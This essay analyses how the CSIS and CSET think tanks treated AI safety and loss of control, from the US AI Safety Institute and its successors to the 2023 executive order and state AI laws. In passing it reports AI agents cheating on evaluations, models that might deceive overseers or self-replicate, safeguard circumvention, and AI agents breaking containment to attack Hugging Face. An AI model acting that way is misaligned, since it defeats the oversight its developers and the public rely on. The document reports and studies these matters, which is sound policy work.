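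This quickly written commentary has also aged badly. Frank's second part dates the then-upcoming French summit to the fall of 2023, an obvious slip. More seriously, Allen and Adamson wrote in 2024 that the Bletchley Declaration had left AI safety "firmly entrenched" as a top policy concern, and less than a year later Caroli asked whether it had vanished.

The January 2026 conference is the strongest evidence here of CSIS's priorities, because an organization shows more of them in what it plans for months than in what a fellow writes in a few days. CSIS had to find a sponsor, secure two ambassadors and coordinate with the Indian government for a summit about adoption. The governance panel may have covered safety, but the published program does not list it as a topic.

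Staff turnover limits what readers can infer about an institution from any one commentary. CSIS now lists Frank, Adamson, Caroli, Allen and McCullough as former staff, so Caroli's concern about guardrails will last there only if a colleague takes it up. In July 2026, Shea-Blymyer was still writing at CSET about why AI systems misbehave.

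## CSIS proposals for the US AI Safety Institute and the international network

Allen and Adamson had judged the Seoul summit a success mainly because more governments were founding AI safety institutes. In the fall of 2024 they published detailed proposals for those institutes. This time they chose the subjects themselves, without a summit host setting the agenda, and the words "loss of control" do not appear in the paper. They argued that safety would earn public trust and so speed up AI adoption. Biden administration officials were already making that argument, and parts of it survived under President Trump.

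### What the US institute was set up to do

The British and American governments announced the first two AI safety institutes at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The American one started work in early 2024 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. It researched AI safety, worked with companies to test models before release, and wrote guidance for developers. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, wanted each of these jobs to inform the others.

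The institute had no power to compel anyone, so it relied on developers to let it test their models voluntarily. Kelly said that all the leading developers had agreed to. More than 200 organizations joined a consortium to help the institute with research and guidance. Congress had not written the institute into law, so an administration could rename it or change its duties without Congress's approval. On October 21, 2024, a group of developers that included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI asked Congress to authorize the institute before the end of the year.

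One of the institute's early products was guidance titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Dual-use foundation models are large general-purpose models that could also help someone do serious harm. The title covers misuse but not loss of control, the other half of the Bletchley agenda. Allen and Adamson cite the guidance as an example of what institutes were producing, along with testing toolkits from Britain and Singapore and Japanese guidelines for business. None of these is specifically about loss of control, though a testing toolkit could be used for that too.

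### Proposals for the network

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit. Its first members were the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya, Australia and the European Union. In CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Allen and Adamson tried to give the network a clearer purpose before its first meeting that November. They reviewed the public statements of the institutes and of government officials, and found nine functions that an institute might have:

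1. research on tools for AI safety
2. developing and sharing evaluation tools
3. testing AI systems
4. publishing standards and guidelines
5. explaining its research and guidance to the public
6. forming consortia of researchers and interested groups
7. promoting safety guidelines abroad
8. investigating breaches of domestic rules
9. encouraging AI innovation at home

Most network members planned to focus on the first seven of the nine functions. Only the EU AI Office had a regulatory role, under the AI Act. None of the functions is tied to a particular danger, so an institute could work only on fake images, or only on models that resist control, and still fit the list.

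Funding was limited for most members of the international network, at around $10 million a year. Britain had far more, roughly £50 million ($65 million) a year. The Biden administration had asked Congress for another $47.7 million for the US institute and related work on AI research, standards and testing. Canada had promised C$50 million (about US$36 million) without specifying a period. The more established institutes employed 20 to 30 people, and the EU AI Office expected to have about 50 in its safety unit.

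Because budgets were limited, Allen and Adamson wanted the network to do a few projects well. They wanted it to start with a shared research agenda and then agree on how to test models, beginning with what members mean by terms such as "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They suggested meeting perhaps every six months and exchanging researchers, which is cheap. They also thought members might draw up a comprehensive list of the specific risks they would test for, but did not suggest any entries. The list was the paper's best opportunity to address loss of control, because members would have had to decide whether to include it.

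In its paper, CSIS proposed that countries contributing more money, time and expertise should have more influence in the international network. It wanted the United States to lead but said the country should commit enough resources to deserve the position, since Britain had the stronger claim by the paper's own figures.

Their reasons for wanting American leadership were partly commercial. The EU AI Office had until May 2025 to develop codes of practice for the developers of the most powerful models, nearly all of them American, and it might draw on the network's work. Taking part in the network would give Washington a chance to shape norms that Europe might apply to American companies. Allen and Adamson were worried about European regulation and do not discuss China, the usual rival in arguments about competition. TIME called China's absence from the network notable in its report on the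 first meeting.

The CSIS proposals supported opening the network to more countries, provided that applicants could show enough expertise to contribute. Kenya and Australia, both founding members, might have failed that test, since neither had yet said clearly whether it would set up an institute.

### Brakes and crash tests

Allen and Adamson credited their definition of AI safety to the Bletchley Declaration and, like the US institute, limited the term to risks from the most advanced systems. The Declaration lists loss of control beside misuse, so their definition should have led them to include it. But the risks they described ranged from deepfakes to "the use of AI for bioterrorism", both of which are misuse. They added that new risks would emerge as AI became more capable, but didn't name any.

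Allen and Adamson divided technical safety into assurance, robustness and specification, the same three parts that Arnold and Toner had used at CSET in 2021. For Arnold and Toner, assurance included control of a running system. The CSIS paper defines it as understanding how a model makes decisions and why it behaves as it does. This definition leaves out control, which would have been the natural place to discuss systems that resist it. Specification, or designing a model that produces the intended results, is the part closest to that subject, but Allen and Adamson give it one line.

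They mentioned stopping an AI system once, writing that safety builds trust "by allowing people to pause, stop, or change course as needed". They compared safety to a car's brakes, which slow the car but also make people willing to drive fast, and argued that better safety work would likewise let people adopt AI faster. The comparison holds only if the brakes work when needed, and in a loss of control they don't. It also assumes that people in a hurry won't disable the brakes, as Uber's engineers did.

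The second comparison is with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that crash-tests new cars and rates their safety with up to five stars. Buyers can see the ratings for free, and carmakers advertise good ones, which makes safety a selling point. Allen and Adamson hoped that AI companies would one day tell customers that a model had passed an institute's tests.

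NHTSA does more than award stars, however. Garance Burke of the Associated Press, who made the same comparison in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), noted that the government also prescribes national safety standards. A car also cannot recognize a crash test or look for a way around it, whereas AI agents sometimes find ways to cheat. The web page of the US institute's successor, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, features a research post titled "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations".

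In May 2024, Allen and Adamson thought criticism of the Seoul summit's broader agenda had some merit. By the fall, they saw an advantage in the summits' turn toward adoption, because it could help move the rhetoric about AI safety from "doom and gloom" to "safety for trust, adoption, and innovation", which they called "a far more politically salient message". They advised the institutes to keep using the summits as a stage for as long as they continued.

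CSIS disclosed that Microsoft had funded the paper. Microsoft also belonged to the institute's consortium and had signed the October letter to Congress. The argument that safety helps sell products suited the company's interests. But these ties don't show that Microsoft shaped the argument, because Kelly had already made it in a CSIS interview, saying that "safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation".

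### Safety as a selling point

Arguing that testing helps American companies made good political sense. The institute had no basis in law, so it needed support from both parties and from industry. A warning about catastrophe was not going to win over the incoming administration, as Vice President Vance's speech in Paris soon confirmed. The commercial argument gave Republicans a reason to keep the institute, and they did.

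Industry support also continued. The two groups that had organized the 2024 letters to Congress backed the institute after the Trump administration renamed it. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, wanted it to have the resources to "help America win the global AI race", according to CIO Dive. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said its work showed an understanding that "innovation and security must go hand in hand". In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the institute in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Companies had asked Congress in October 2024 to do this by the end of that year.

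The framing is flawed because it gives a reason to test only for problems customers would notice, such as a chatbot inventing facts or insulting them. Loss of control can begin where there are no customers, for example when a developer uses a new model in its own research before release. An agent that hid its actions from the company's engineers might leave no trace in the finished product. Companies also face less pressure to report such cases. After the break-in at Hugging Face, CNAS (2026) relayed a warning from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, that incidents contained within a lab's own systems can stay hidden.

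The argument from trust has another weakness. If people adopt AI without waiting for anyone to test it, safety work is no longer needed to speed up adoption. The case for funding it then gets weaker just as more depends on the technology, whereas that dependence would strengthen an argument based on danger.

Allen and Adamson could answer that a well-funded institute with access to the models can test for anything, regardless of the slogan used to secure its funding. This is probably their best defense, and it depends on what the institutes chose to test.

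### The San Francisco meeting

The network first met in San Francisco on November 20, 2024, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election. Several of the paper's proposals came about there, though Allen and Adamson were close enough to official thinking that they may have been describing plans as much as influencing them. The US institute became the first chair. All ten members adopted a mission statement and four priorities, including safety research and better testing practices, according to NIST's fact sheet on the meeting (2024).

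The members had also run a first joint test, in which experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried their methods on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They measured its general academic knowledge, abilities in several languages, and how often it made things up when answering from a limited set of material. The exercise showed that small differences in method can affect the results, which supports Allen and Adamson's advice to agree on methods before attempting anything more ambitious.

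The network's first research agenda was on synthetic content (images, sound and text made by AI), including deepfakes, one of the two examples in the CSIS paper. It covered fraud, impersonation and sexual images made without consent. Governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to the subject, counting only the first year of South Korea's four-year pledge. The US government also announced a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), to study models in fields such as nuclear, biological and cyber security. Its work on biological security addressed the paper's other example, bioterrorism. The taskforce's stated aims were to maintain American leadership in AI and to stop adversaries from misusing American technology.

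TIME reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called loss of control a serious concern during a panel discussion and named it separately from misuse. He also supported mandatory testing of advanced models. Raimondo repeated the case that Kelly had made at CSIS: "Safety breeds trust. Trust speeds adoption."

The American and British institutes had published early results that week from tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. They measured its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and found that users could routinely get around its safeguards. Apart from the software tasks, the tests were about what a person could do with the model. The institutes did not report on whether it might act against its developers.

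### From safety institute to CAISI

The US institute did not take part in the February 2025 Paris summit, which Allen and Adamson had recommended as a venue, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In late May the administration still planned to keep "safety" in the institute's new name, but on June 3 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

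Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", MeriTalk reported. His remarks at an awards ceremony a week earlier were closer to Allen and Adamson's position. He said people want a place where they can ask, "Is this a safe model?", and that the government would answer without regulating anyone, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

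According to NIST (2025), CAISI became the companies' "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing. NIST now describes CAISI's mission as evaluating models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assessing the state of international competition, and guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

The list omits loss of control, and the word "demonstrable" makes it harder to include. Testers can show that a model helps with a chemical synthesis, but it is much harder to demonstrate that a model which behaves well when observed would behave badly when unobserved. The mission mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in reference to adversaries' AI systems.

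In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (2025), Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka interpret the renaming as a sign of a deeper shift in the country's goals for AI policy. The shift was real, but the CSIS paper shows how much of the language was already in place. Because safety had already become a means to adoption, an administration that wanted adoption could continue the tests without calling them safety work. Allen discussed the renaming on CSIS's AI Policy Podcast.

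The network also dropped "safety" from its name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and it has published a list of key practices and open questions in its field, according to NIST. The emphasis on measurement fits the common testing methods that Allen and Adamson had asked for, but the name doesn't specify which dangers the members want to measure.

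### CAISI in 2026

CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since then. Fall appears to be the same person who became a vice president at CSIS in October.

ABC News reported in November that CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It evidently never received the increase Biden requested in 2024. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on AI models. Its officials have lately had to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this arrangement will soften its findings, while others hope it will bring more attention and money.

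Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described CAISI as "sidelined" and only peripherally involved when the administration restricted two Anthropic models and delayed one from OpenAI. This weakens the political case for the trust framing, which helped the institute survive but brought it no money and little influence.

Its work has followed the mission closely. It assessed two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and agreed to help evaluate AI tools when federal agencies buy them. NIST's AI consortium now focuses on innovation and adoption.

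In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark it had built with CAISI. It contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it and found that they usually answered even after recognizing that a question might be dangerous. Scale had asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government picked chemistry.

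By then CAISI had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which includes President Trump's preferred term for AI.

The July break-ins made control a separate subject, which two years of institute-building had not done. At CSIS, Mehta's *Out of Bounds* (2026) traced the attack on Hugging Face to flaws in the labs' cybersecurity and in the regulatory structures that oversee AI. Allen and Adamson had been satisfied with voluntary testing and market incentives. Helen Toner of CSET joined a CSIS panel on the policy response, *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*, and spoke to The New York Times about whether companies can still monitor and control their models (CSET, *The A.I.s Are Already Out of Control*, 2026). CNAS connected the problem directly to the institute, calling for a larger CAISI and more alignment research.

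On October 20 CAISI, the National Security Agency and other agencies issued guidance on "SI control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions in the real world that their users did not intend. The definition is broader than loss of control, since it also covers an agent that people notice and stop at once. The guidance contains ten practices for handling incidents that occur while organizations train and evaluate models (NSA, 2026). Customers never see this stage of development, and the argument from trust had given nobody a reason to examine it.

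A month later, CAISI returned to misuse. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on November 24, it asked for comments by February 22, 2027 on draft guidance about measuring uplift, the help an AI model gives a person beyond what they could already do.

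## Analysis of the 2023 executive order, its repeal and later US rules

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 set out much of the work that the new US AI Safety Institute took up. It also named the evasion of human control as one of three dangers from advanced models. Analysts at CSIS and CSET wrote about the order within weeks, but neither center's overview mentions that clause. When researchers at the two centers later defended state AI laws, they based their arguments on innovation, national security and public trust.

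### What the order asked of frontier developers

The order ran to 36 pages and dealt with visas, civil rights and much else besides frontier AI. Its rules for the most capable systems applied to "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives three examples of such a risk:

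- making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The first two are misuse. The third comes close to loss of control, because operators cannot reliably detect the conduct of a system that deceives them. But the wording could describe either a model that hides its actions or a person who uses a model to get around oversight.

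The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. Within 90 days, the Commerce Department had to require reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to. The companies would describe their planned and ongoing training runs, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-team tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, the reports had to cover any tests on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The last subject also bears on loss of control, because a model that can copy itself to other machines is hard to switch off. But the order did not require companies to test for self-replication, so a company that had never done so had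 nothing to report on it.

The order provisionally covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners had to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, which at full speed would reach the 10^26 threshold in about twelve days.

The government's own testing duties were narrower than the order's definition. The Energy Department had to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure and energy threats, but its instructions did not mention models that deceive. The order therefore raised the problem of control but did not explain it or assign an agency to study it.

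### First reactions at CSIS and CSET

James A. Lewis, Emily Benson and Michael Frank published CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* in the days before the Bletchley summit. They called the order "levelheaded" because it avoided phrases like "existential risk" and concentrated on concrete problems, listing security and safety, privacy, and discrimination. They did not mention its clause on evading control or its item on self-replication. They may not yet have worked through the full text, since they refer to the order's fact sheet and quote a sentence on reporting that differs from the wording of the reporting provisions. Frank, at least, knew the subject, since he discussed "rogue AI" in his summit debrief shortly afterward.

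They gave more space to biology. The order set standards for biological synthesis in federally funded projects. They wrote that many experts saw this area as the most likely near-term risk from AI, but that the limit to federal funding narrowed the standards' reach. They expected companies to complain about leaked trade secrets under the red-teaming rule, but thought it would make developers consider the effects of their products more seriously. They also saw a growing "mission creep", with the administration mixing economic and trade policy with national security.

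They called Congress the biggest obstacle to making AI safer. A president can use only the powers that Congress has already granted, and they thought new privacy legislation, for example, was unlikely.

Tessa Baker covered the order's safety provisions in CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, a blog post that collected colleagues' first impressions and warned that these did not necessarily represent the center's view. Baker quotes the definition of a dual-use foundation model but leaves out the three examples that follow, one of which is evasion of human control. The post says that the risks from AI are far more varied than chatbots that help terrorists, or "threats that might go boom". It recommends collecting information about the widest possible range of dangers, which could include loss of control, but gives no examples of its own.

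CSET's staff also criticized the computing threshold. They knew of no model that met it, and thought it would catch models that broke new ground rather than models that posed a certain level of risk. They suggested adding other measures, such as a model's benchmark scores or how much society depended on it. This is sound advice for products already on the market. For loss of control, the computing threshold has an advantage because officials can apply it before training begins. Benchmark scores and social dependence can only be measured later, when a model that deceives its developers may already be in use inside the company.

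According to CSET (2023), officials expected the next generation of models to cross the order's threshold. CSET's newsletter of November 16, 2023 lists other work the order prompted, including another post by Steph Batalis and Vikram Venkatram, on screening DNA orders, and an article by Batalis in *Foreign Policy* on whether chatbots can help someone build a bioweapon. Shortly before Biden signed the order, CSET published *Regulating the AI Frontier*, by Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, and Jessica Ji's explainer on red-teaming.

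Paul Scharre of CNAS, a similar think tank, did quote the clause and comment on it. His comments appeared in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2023), an annotated selection from the order published three days after the signing, so he wrote under similar time pressure.

CSET held a panel on progress under the order on January 31, 2024, three days after the deadline for the reporting rule. Of the 38 tasks that research analyst Luke Koslosky followed, agencies had completed 11 and were working on 25, and the status of the other two was hard to judge. Jack Corrigan praised the timetable for protecting critical infrastructure. Heather Frase, who worked on AI assessment, pointed out that many of the directives only told agencies to make plans or write guidance, and that carrying them out would take money. The report on the panel in The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, does not mention developers' reports,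 but a short news story may well have left them out.

### The repeal and the AI Action Plan

President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to King & Spalding's *Trump Administration Early Executive Orders Signal Shift in AI Policy*. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for "America's global AI dominance", as quoted in Kumayama, Levi and Ridgway's *AI*.

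Agencies had already finished much of the work Biden had ordered. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, expected the completed reports and recommendations to stay in place unless agencies replaced them, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. The US AI Safety Institute also survived because the Commerce Department had created it under its own authority, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* explained. Frazier's *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (2025) named the reversal of the government's new infrastructure for testing frontier models as one of the repeal's main effects. The repeal also removed the basis for the reporting rule, under which officials would have learned of a worrying test for self-replication.

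The two centers' reactions to the repeal are harder to document than their reactions to the order, but that doesn't mean they were indifferent. Researchers at both had noted the order's limits before it was repealed. Lewis, Benson and Frank had written that AI rules needed lasting support from industry and would be limited without Congress, and Frase had said that the order could not solve the problems alone. The order is still an editors' pick in CSET's database of AI laws and policies, where it is described as "now defunct" (AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*).

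The administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan proposed federal research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, but the political argument was mainly about the states. The Center for American Progress (2025) quoted the plan's phrase "states with burdensome AI regulations" as evidence of the administration's fears. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the plan endorsed a limited form of preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal ones. CSIS hosted Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, to discuss the plan publicly. Think tanks invite officials of every administration, so the invitation is weak evidence of what CSIS researchers thought of the plan.

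### State laws and the attempts to block them

With no federal statute in place, states wrote their own. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, including a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. New York passed its own frontier-model law, the RAISE Act, later that year. The Carnegie Endowment noted that state bills aimed at AI developers mostly concern transparency. CSIS covered both laws in podcast episodes.

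Republicans in Congress had tried to stop such laws before California passed its own. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget package. A five-year compromise in the Senate found little support, and on July 1 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. Opposition to the ban was weaker than that vote suggests. The Center for American Progress attributed the defeat to how the drafters had adapted the ban to budget rules, and noted that Senator Ted Cruz had promised to bring it back.

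Three CSET researchers, Jessica Ji, Vikram Venkatram and Mina Narayanan, opposed the ban in *The Hill* on June 19, while the Senate was considering it. CSET's *States are regulating AI when Congress won’t. Don’t take away their power* (2025) summarizes their warning that the ban would undermine efforts to strengthen American innovation and national security. Supporters of the ban said they were protecting innovation, so the researchers were disputing their opponents' strongest argument.

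On December 11, after another attempt in Congress had failed, Trump signed an order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and took steps to withhold broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump's Order Targeting State AI Laws*, Bateman, Leicht and colleagues (2025) thought the order drew even more attention to Congress. Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, responded to the order the next day in CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*.

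Mehta begins by conceding a good deal. States considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted over 100, and the existing patchwork of state privacy laws already burdens small companies. He calls preemption "a worthwhile goal", provided that a federal framework comes with it. The trouble with the order was its sequence, since it attacked state laws at once and left federal legislation for some later date. He gives four reasons for objecting:

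1. Americans want rules. In a Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development. Overriding state laws would deepen distrust and slow adoption while China speeds up its own.
2. The urgency is false, because there is little evidence that state laws are slowing AI development.
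3. The order antagonizes legislators whose experiments could inform a national law, and it would probably end up in court.
4. The United States cannot ask other countries for uniform rules while it has none at home.

The first and fourth reasons against the administration's order are based on the administration's own aims, adoption and international leadership. Mehta's case resembles the argument from trust that Allen and Adamson made for the AI safety institutes a year earlier.

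Mehta lists "model safety" first among the public's concerns, followed by copyright, suicide linked to chatbots, deepfakes, children's safety and automated decisions about housing or loans. He does not elaborate on any of them or mention that California had just made loss of control a reportable incident. He recommends building a federal law on model cards, in which developers describe a model and its tests, and on scaling frameworks, in which they promise stronger safeguards as models become more capable. Some companies' frameworks cover models that might evade control, so a law built on them could address loss of control even though he does not ask for it.

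### What an argument for regulation reveals about its author

None of these arguments depends on the risk of losing control of AI. The CSET researchers' case based on innovation and security, at least as the center summarizes it, would hold even if no AI system ever acted against its operators, and so would all four of Mehta's reasons. Voters would still distrust the technology, states would still learn from their experiments, and foreign governments would still ask what rules Washington followed.

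That describes the arguments much better than it describes the people who made them. Someone writing to stop a policy chooses reasons that might persuade the people in charge of it, and in 2025 those people cared about China and economic growth. An author who feared loss of control most could have written the same commentary as Mehta. Mehta had worked on testing AI models at Google, and seven months after the commentary he wrote about the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

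Writing about preemption also gives limited evidence of a writer's views on AI risk, because the dispute is about who should regulate. A writer can defend the states' authority without having a view on any particular rule. A ten-year ban on state AI laws would probably have blocked SB 53's provision on loss of control as well as laws on deepfakes. By opposing the ban, Ji, Venkatram and Narayanan helped keep the loss-of-control provision possible, whatever they thought of the risk.

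Remarks that the argument did not require are better evidence of the writers' views. Lewis, Benson and Frank could have described the order without praising the absence of "existential risk". The praise suggests that they wanted Washington to discuss AI in less dramatic terms, more than that they thought the danger was small. Mehta's remark that state laws often address "substantiated areas of harm" implies a standard of proof that loss of control would have met poorly in 2025, much as it fits poorly into CAISI's later mission to test for "demonstrable" risks. Whatever the writers believed, neither text gave lawmakers a reason to regulate the risk of losing control.

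### Federal rules in 2026

In March 2026 the administration published its National AI Framework. CSIS discussed it on the AI Policy Podcast and held an event on March 30 to explain it.

A larger change came on June 2, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Anthropic's release of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, had alarmed the White House. Scientific American (2026) called the order a major shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the "course correction" but said it could not undo "the years wasted", according to CIO Dive. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* noted that some of the new order's tasks resembled those in Biden's.

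| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Mandatory reports | Voluntary cooperation |
| How a model qualifies | Size, general use and serious risk, with a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations for reports | Decision by the director of the National Security Agency |
| Dangers it singles out in models | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Advanced cyber capabilities |
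| What the government receives | Records and red-team results | Access to the model before release |

The newer order is weaker in most respects. Earlier drafts set 90 days of access before release, and the final version cut this to 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order is stronger in one respect, because officials with access to a model can test it themselves instead of reading the developer's account. But they use a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to choose which models to examine, so a model that is good at deceiving its overseers but mediocre at hacking might never be selected.

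The timing is also a weakness, because access that starts 30 days before release cannot cover what a model does while a company uses it internally. After the July attack on Hugging Face, Toner argued in *Fortune* that oversight must extend beyond pre-release testing to the advanced AI that companies use themselves (CSET). Her argument for regulation does rest on what AI systems may do against their developers' wishes.

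Congress has not yet decided whether to preempt state AI laws. Two days after Trump signed the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a framework that would write existing federal AI programs into law and override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The framework paired preemption with federal legislation, as Mehta had asked. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the framework did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

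States kept legislating despite the December order. In September, 23 of them urged Congress to regulate AI, warning of risks to national security and infrastructure (ABC News, *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*, 2026). After the November elections, Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an analysis from the libertarian Cato Institute, that the new Congress seemed eager for strict AI regulation. Any such law would still have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation.

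## CSET's study of costly signals and the OpenAI board crisis

In October 2023, CSET published a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI credible. It dealt mainly with rival states misreading each other, but one passage compared OpenAI with Anthropic. Helen Toner, one of the paper's three authors, sat on OpenAI's board, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, objected to the comparison. In November the board fired Altman, then agreed to take him back, and Toner left the board.

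### Where the idea of a costly signal comes from

A promise is easy to make, so a rival has little reason to believe it. Scholars of international relations have long studied what makes some statements and actions more credible than others, and much of their answer is that costly ones are more credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) takes an example from the political scientist James Fearon. A country that mobilizes its troops in a crisis spends a lot of money and effort, which shows other countries that it cares about the outcome. Mobilizing also changes the country's own incentives, because it is now more likely to win a war.

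Fearon distinguished two ways of sending such a signal, tying one's hands and sinking costs. Quek later divided costly signals into four types, which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner applied to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

| Type | When the sender pays | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if the sender breaks the promise | A public commitment to test AI models |
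| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens afterward | Large test facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future, to keep the commitment going | Accounting for the chips in data centers |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance of recovering them | Investment in models that people can interpret |

CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. Taken literally, this definition covers only the first row of the table. A government that builds a test facility, for example, has spent the money whether or not it keeps its word. Patell and Guest's looser definition, in which a signal works by changing any of several kinds of cost, fits all four types better.

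### Military and democratic AI

The first of the paper's three case studies covers military AI and autonomous weapons. One signal in this field is the declaration on responsible military use of AI that the US State Department issued in early 2023. CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) called it a good step and urged the United States to get its closest allies to join. The declaration constrains the United States only if others would penalize it for noncompliance, and more signatories would make that more likely.

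*Decoding Intentions* compares the present with the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which Washington gained a direct line to Moscow. It argues that signaling is harder now because many more governments and companies can send or misunderstand signals. Private companies lead much of the work on AI, and a foreign government may read a company's product launch as a statement of American policy.

The second case study covers what the US government calls democratic AI, meaning AI designed and used with commitments to human rights, civil liberties and privacy. The authors warn that signaling these commitments can bring costs the United States did not plan for. Some American partners do not share these values and may take offense, and critics can accuse the United States of hypocrisy when its own conduct falls short.

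### The comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic

The third case study is about companies that build large language models. In March 2023, OpenAI published a system card with its GPT-4 model, describing the model's risks and the tests OpenAI had run. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner write that researchers who wanted to understand those risks received the card well, but that it was less successful as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it.

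OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a low-key "research preview". It ran on an older model, GPT-3.5, which other customers were already using, and the authors presume this is why OpenAI saw no need for such detailed safety testing. After ChatGPT became a sensation, competitors tried to speed up or get around their internal safety and ethics reviews, and Google set up a "green lane" to release products sooner. The authors see this as the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

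Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable one. The authors thought this showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to set off. They classified the lost revenue as an installment cost, which the company could not recover. They wrote that Anthropic's motive was to promote industry norms and not to make up the losses later with a larger market share.

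This argument has a gap. A costly signal is supposed to let outsiders infer a motive from what the sender gave up, but classifying Anthropic's cost requires knowing its motive first. If the company expected its restraint to win over customers, investors or engineers who care about safety, the cost was reducible, and the delay looks more like an investment.

A company can also have ordinary reasons to wait. Its product may not be ready, or it may want a competitor to be the first to find out what the public will tolerate from a chatbot. To outsiders, these reasons look the same as restraint, because either way there is no product to buy. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, later said that Anthropic had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle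 amid growing competition in sector*. Her remark shows that safety can have commercial value, but it doesn't prove that the delay was a marketing decision.

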